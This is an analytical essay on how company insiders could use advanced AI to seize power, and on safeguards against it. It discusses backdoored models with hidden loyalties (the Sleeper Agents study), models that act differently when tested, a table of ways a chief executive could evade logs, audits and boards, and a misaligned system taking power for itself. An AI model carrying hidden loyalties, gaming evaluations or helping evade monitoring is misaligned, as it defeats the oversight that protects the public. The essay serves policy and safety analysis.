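Competition could make exclusive access impossible. If a rival had a similar model within weeks, defenders could use it to find and block whatever the first group was attempting. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an online essay about AI progress accelerating out of public view, expected "a ton of competition" and thought a sudden jump unlikely. That seems right if AI speeds up research at every company by about the same amount. But if the leading company's AI is also the best at research, the company's lead could grow every month until something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, slowed it down.

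The remaining premise is that someone could train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it served one person while appearing to serve its users. An army might then adopt the model, and the next model that this model helped to build might inherit the loyalty. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a simpler hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

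Reacting to a date is much easier than working for one person's interests across thousands of unfamiliar situations. A loyalty learned from examples about office email might not affect how a model controlled a drone. The premise would be false if hidden loyalties generally failed to carry over to new situations, or if evaluators could reliably find them. But a leader with obedient AI workers and a large enough lead might not need hidden loyalties, which would be most useful for influencing systems that other people control.

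Insiders need not plan a coup from the start. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. They might begin with harmless projects and gradually start using the model for their own ends. Abuse inside a company usually needs people to carry it out and leaves a paper trail, but a capable model could reduce both the need for people and the records left behind.

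### Who would run the safeguards

The table combines proposals from both groups of authors. The last column gives likely ways round each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who would operate it | How a determined chief executive could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules that bind executives | An internal team enforces them, and a separate board makes the final decisions | Replace the board, or describe a project so vaguely that the rules allow it |
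| Logs that leaders cannot alter | Security staff, with a copy outside the company | Use computers that do not report to the log |
| Several teams with access to the best models | Staff who manage accounts, under the board's rules | Choose loyal teams, or give the others a weaker version |
| Independent checks for hidden loyalties | Outside evaluators | Show them one model and use another, or add the loyalty afterwards |
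| Disclosure to several outside bodies | The board, which decides what to send | Delay the reports, leave things out, or win over the recipients |

Stix and colleagues want each developer to write an internal usage policy that sets out who may use a model inside the company and for what. An internal deployment team would test the model and enforce the technical limits. A separate board would decide whether the company could use the model at all. The board would preferably include outside experts, because employees have more conflicts of interest. To bind executives, the software would have to treat their requests like anyone else's. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an outside board may fail if other people can disband or overrule it, citing what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

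A company can make its logs hard to alter by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches it. If an outside body receives the latest code every hour, even the people who run the servers can't secretly recalculate the whole chain of codes. Sending the code doesn't reveal what the entries contain.

A log covers only the computers that send data to it, so Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share information about how they use their computing power. If a company owns 100,000 chips and its logs account for 96,000, it should have to explain the other 4,000. Most might be broken or idle, but 4,000 chips could run many copies of a model for a project that isn't in any log.

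Davidson and colleagues propose that developers share their strongest models with several independent groups. A safety team with access to the same model as the chief executive could learn what it can do and use it to look for hacking or suspicious code. This proposal conflicts somewhat with Stix and colleagues' advice to give fewer people access as models become more capable. A company could partly reconcile the two by choosing those few people from departments with different managers, so that no single project had sole access to the model.

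Evaluators have had some success at finding hidden aims in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This suggests that checks for hidden loyalties need much deeper access than ordinary testing does. Evaluators would also have to confirm that the weights they examined were the ones running on the company's servers.

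Stix and colleagues also propose "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model could and would help with a coup. They leave the method to future research. An evaluator might simulate a company in which an executive asks the model to spy on the directors, then record whether it agrees. A model that recognised the test might refuse during it but agree in real use.

Stix and colleagues propose that companies send a government agency the results of dangerous-capability tests, the internal usage policy and a description of each model when the company starts using it. They suggest the agency could veto some decisions in serious cases. Sending the same reports to a second body makes it harder for a leader to win over everyone who has the information, but only if the two bodies answer to different people, because one president could order two federal agencies to keep quiet. Davidson and colleagues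 also want the legislature to build up its own technical expertise.

### A request for a model without safeguards

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer asks an engineer for a version of the company's newest model that has no safeguards. The chief executive says it is for a secret government contract and that only two other people may use it. The chief executive could be telling the truth, since governments give companies secret work, some of which may involve tasks the public version refuses.

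If the company has no rules, the engineer copies the model to separate servers and sets up three accounts. She may have doubts, but she has no policy to cite, and the chief executive can easily ask someone else. Suppose there is no contract, and the three account holders are using the model to break into a regulator's email and plan how to discredit critical directors. The safety team doesn't know this version exists, so it has no reason to look for it. In a few years an AI agent might set up the servers, and then not even the engineer would know.

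Two-party approval requires a colleague to agree before the software releases the model. The colleague can't check the stated reason, "confidential government work", because he has no clearance for the project. He will probably approve the request because it comes from the chief executive, who can dismiss him. The company gains another witness and a record, which might deter some executives. But the colleague approves only the access, and he won't see what the three people given access do with the model. If he refuses, the chief executive can look for a more willing approver, unless the software shows the refusal to everyone who might be asked next.

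Independent logging and notice to directors would make a bigger difference. The request automatically creates a log entry, and an outside body receives a copy. Within a day, an independent director gets a notice naming the three users, the version, the stated purpose and the date access ends. The director asks to see the contract. If it exists, a director with the right clearance can read it, and the project loses perhaps a few days. If it doesn't, the chief executive has to invent one or explain the request. An auditor who doesn't work for the chief executive can also compare the stated purpose with what the users ask the model to do.

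The chief executive could still say that the contract is too secret for any director to see. To guard against this, the company could require an official at the government agency to confirm, through a known channel, that the contract exists. The chief executive could also ask for the ordinary model and train the safeguards out of it. Stix and colleagues cite a report that some organisations appear to let staff make their own retrained versions of models, which are hard to track. Retraining should therefore trigger the same notice to directors as a request for a copy.

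### What OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues noted evidence that AI companies did not appear to be monitoring internal use of their models. OpenAI has since described extensive monitoring, which it introduced partly in response to failures that its tests had missed. The company saw these failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It paused access, built new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions as well as individual ones.

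OpenAI gave more detail in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The investigators check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

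OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an agent could continue for about an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

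OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, such as programs that run code. Since 7 August, it has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose. But an executive who wanted advice on how to outmanoeuvre the board could get it from a conversation in which the model uses no tools.

The larger problem is that OpenAI built the system to catch models doing things the company did not authorise, and a chief executive's request might look authorised. OpenAI did not mention requests from executives in the August post, and the teams that receive the alerts work for those executives. OpenAI said it had reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time rather than only for a particular task. That could limit what executives can do alone, but OpenAI has not said whether the change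 applies to them.

OpenAI also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, even one it never plans to release. This covers secret projects in principle, although the company's leaders may reject the safeguards their advisers recommend.

In August, OpenAI cited no outside check of the new monitoring. No public evidence shows what would happen if an executive misused a model.

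Anthropic has tried to make the model itself refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a seizure of power has traditionally required, and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". It also forbids Claude from ever helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

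This addresses the worry that AI will replace people who could say no. But Anthropic limits how Claude may resist. Claude may decline openly, but it should not deceive its developers, sabotage their work or try to prevent them from retraining it or shutting it down. These limits have a good safety rationale, since a mistaken model that fought its developers could be very dangerous. They also mean that a chief executive who controlled training could respond to a refusal by retraining the model. Anthropic says in the constitution that it has internal mechanisms meant to stop its official channels from training or using Claude harmfully, but it has published few details.

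The constitution also covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. The executive in the invented example asked for that kind of model, which might not refuse.

The published constitution shows what Anthropic says it wants, but not how Claude would behave. Users can test this only partly. A user who pretends to be Anthropic's chief executive and asks for help with a coup will probably get a refusal. But Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for the company, so the user can't easily tell whether Claude refused because the request was wrong or because it doubted the user's identity. Anthropic could let METR's embedded team run the test through a genuine internal channel and publish the result.

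### Daniel Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, now leads the AI Futures Project. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that the public should know what the most advanced systems can do well before their developers release them. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after developing it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, fearing a public backlash and being shut down.

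His main worry is that too few people would be checking the work. A few dozen employees might have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and an even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. The choices he says they might face include whether the security team could use AI to find out which employees were leaking, and whose side the AI should take if the company and the government disagreed. He thinks they would most likely end up with AI whose goals differ from what they intended, while believing it is safe.

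If the AI worked as intended, the same people would have unprecedented power. Kokotajlo expects even well-meaning leaders to be tempted. For example, they might fear a trial over their earlier reckless decisions and ask the AI how to avoid one.

He also explains why a leader who wanted power might tell the president about the project. If the president knew nothing, a whistleblower could persuade the government to shut it down, but a president who was already helping to protect it from China would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. This is a strong argument for telling more than one outside body.

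Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to develop AGI in secret. Once their models reached an agreed level, companies would publish their internal systems' best scores and explain why they thought those systems were safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would have heavily monitored access to every model a company used internally, and employees could criticise the safety argument online without prior approval. The weights would still be kept from terrorists. The company's leaders would still make the decisions, but many more people could find mistakes. Kokotajlo says he is less confident in these policies than in his general argument.

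### Replies from people who put security first

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will learn from its spies what is happening even if the American public doesn't know. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

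That history also supports the other side, because the spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb programme, so the secrets were worth protecting even though the protection failed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, argued that year in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that American AI companies were on course to leak their most important discoveries to China. He wanted them to lock down their research, partly because a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down and deal with safety problems.

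Rival American companies would also benefit from openness, and they probably can't spy on one another as well as a state can. A published score shows that something works, which may be enough to persuade a competitor's investors or guide its researchers. Access to the model reveals much more, because a competitor could train its own model on the answers. If one in 1,000 of Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers were dishonest, that would be ten people. A company could limit how much each researcher used the model and check their requests, but a determined person might make misuse look like ordinary safety research.

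These risks are much greater for some forms of openness than for others. Letting another person copy the weights adds a possible thief, as the calculations about Anthropic's approval system showed, but letting a director read a summary of internal use adds very little risk. Stix and colleagues prefer to tell cleared staff and government agencies a lot and the public only a little, partly to avoid encouraging a race. Their approach would protect secrets better than Kokotajlo's, but it would leave the public dependent on officials whom a company might have won over.

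Stix and colleagues suggest that once models become important to national security, officials might sit on the board that controls internal use. They also propose that governments offer companies security or electricity in return for information. But officials who know that a company has a powerful model may demand it for themselves, and Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the people who might stage a coup. Splitting the information between the executive and the legislature would reduce this danger, though more recipients would mean more possible leaks.

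A participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that even failed coup attempts could be dangerous. People attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it with a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to keep it under control, which could make it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This is a reason for concern even among people who think a successful coup is too remote to justify much effort. To succeed, a company's leaders would need an extraordinary lead and would still have to overcome police and soldiers whom AI had not replaced.

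Many of the safeguards would be useful even if nobody ever attempted a coup. For example, logs that leaders can't alter would have helped establish who changed Grok's instructions. To spare companies unnecessary work, Stix and colleagues would apply the strictest measures only after tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. But a chief executive who controlled the tests could delay that finding.
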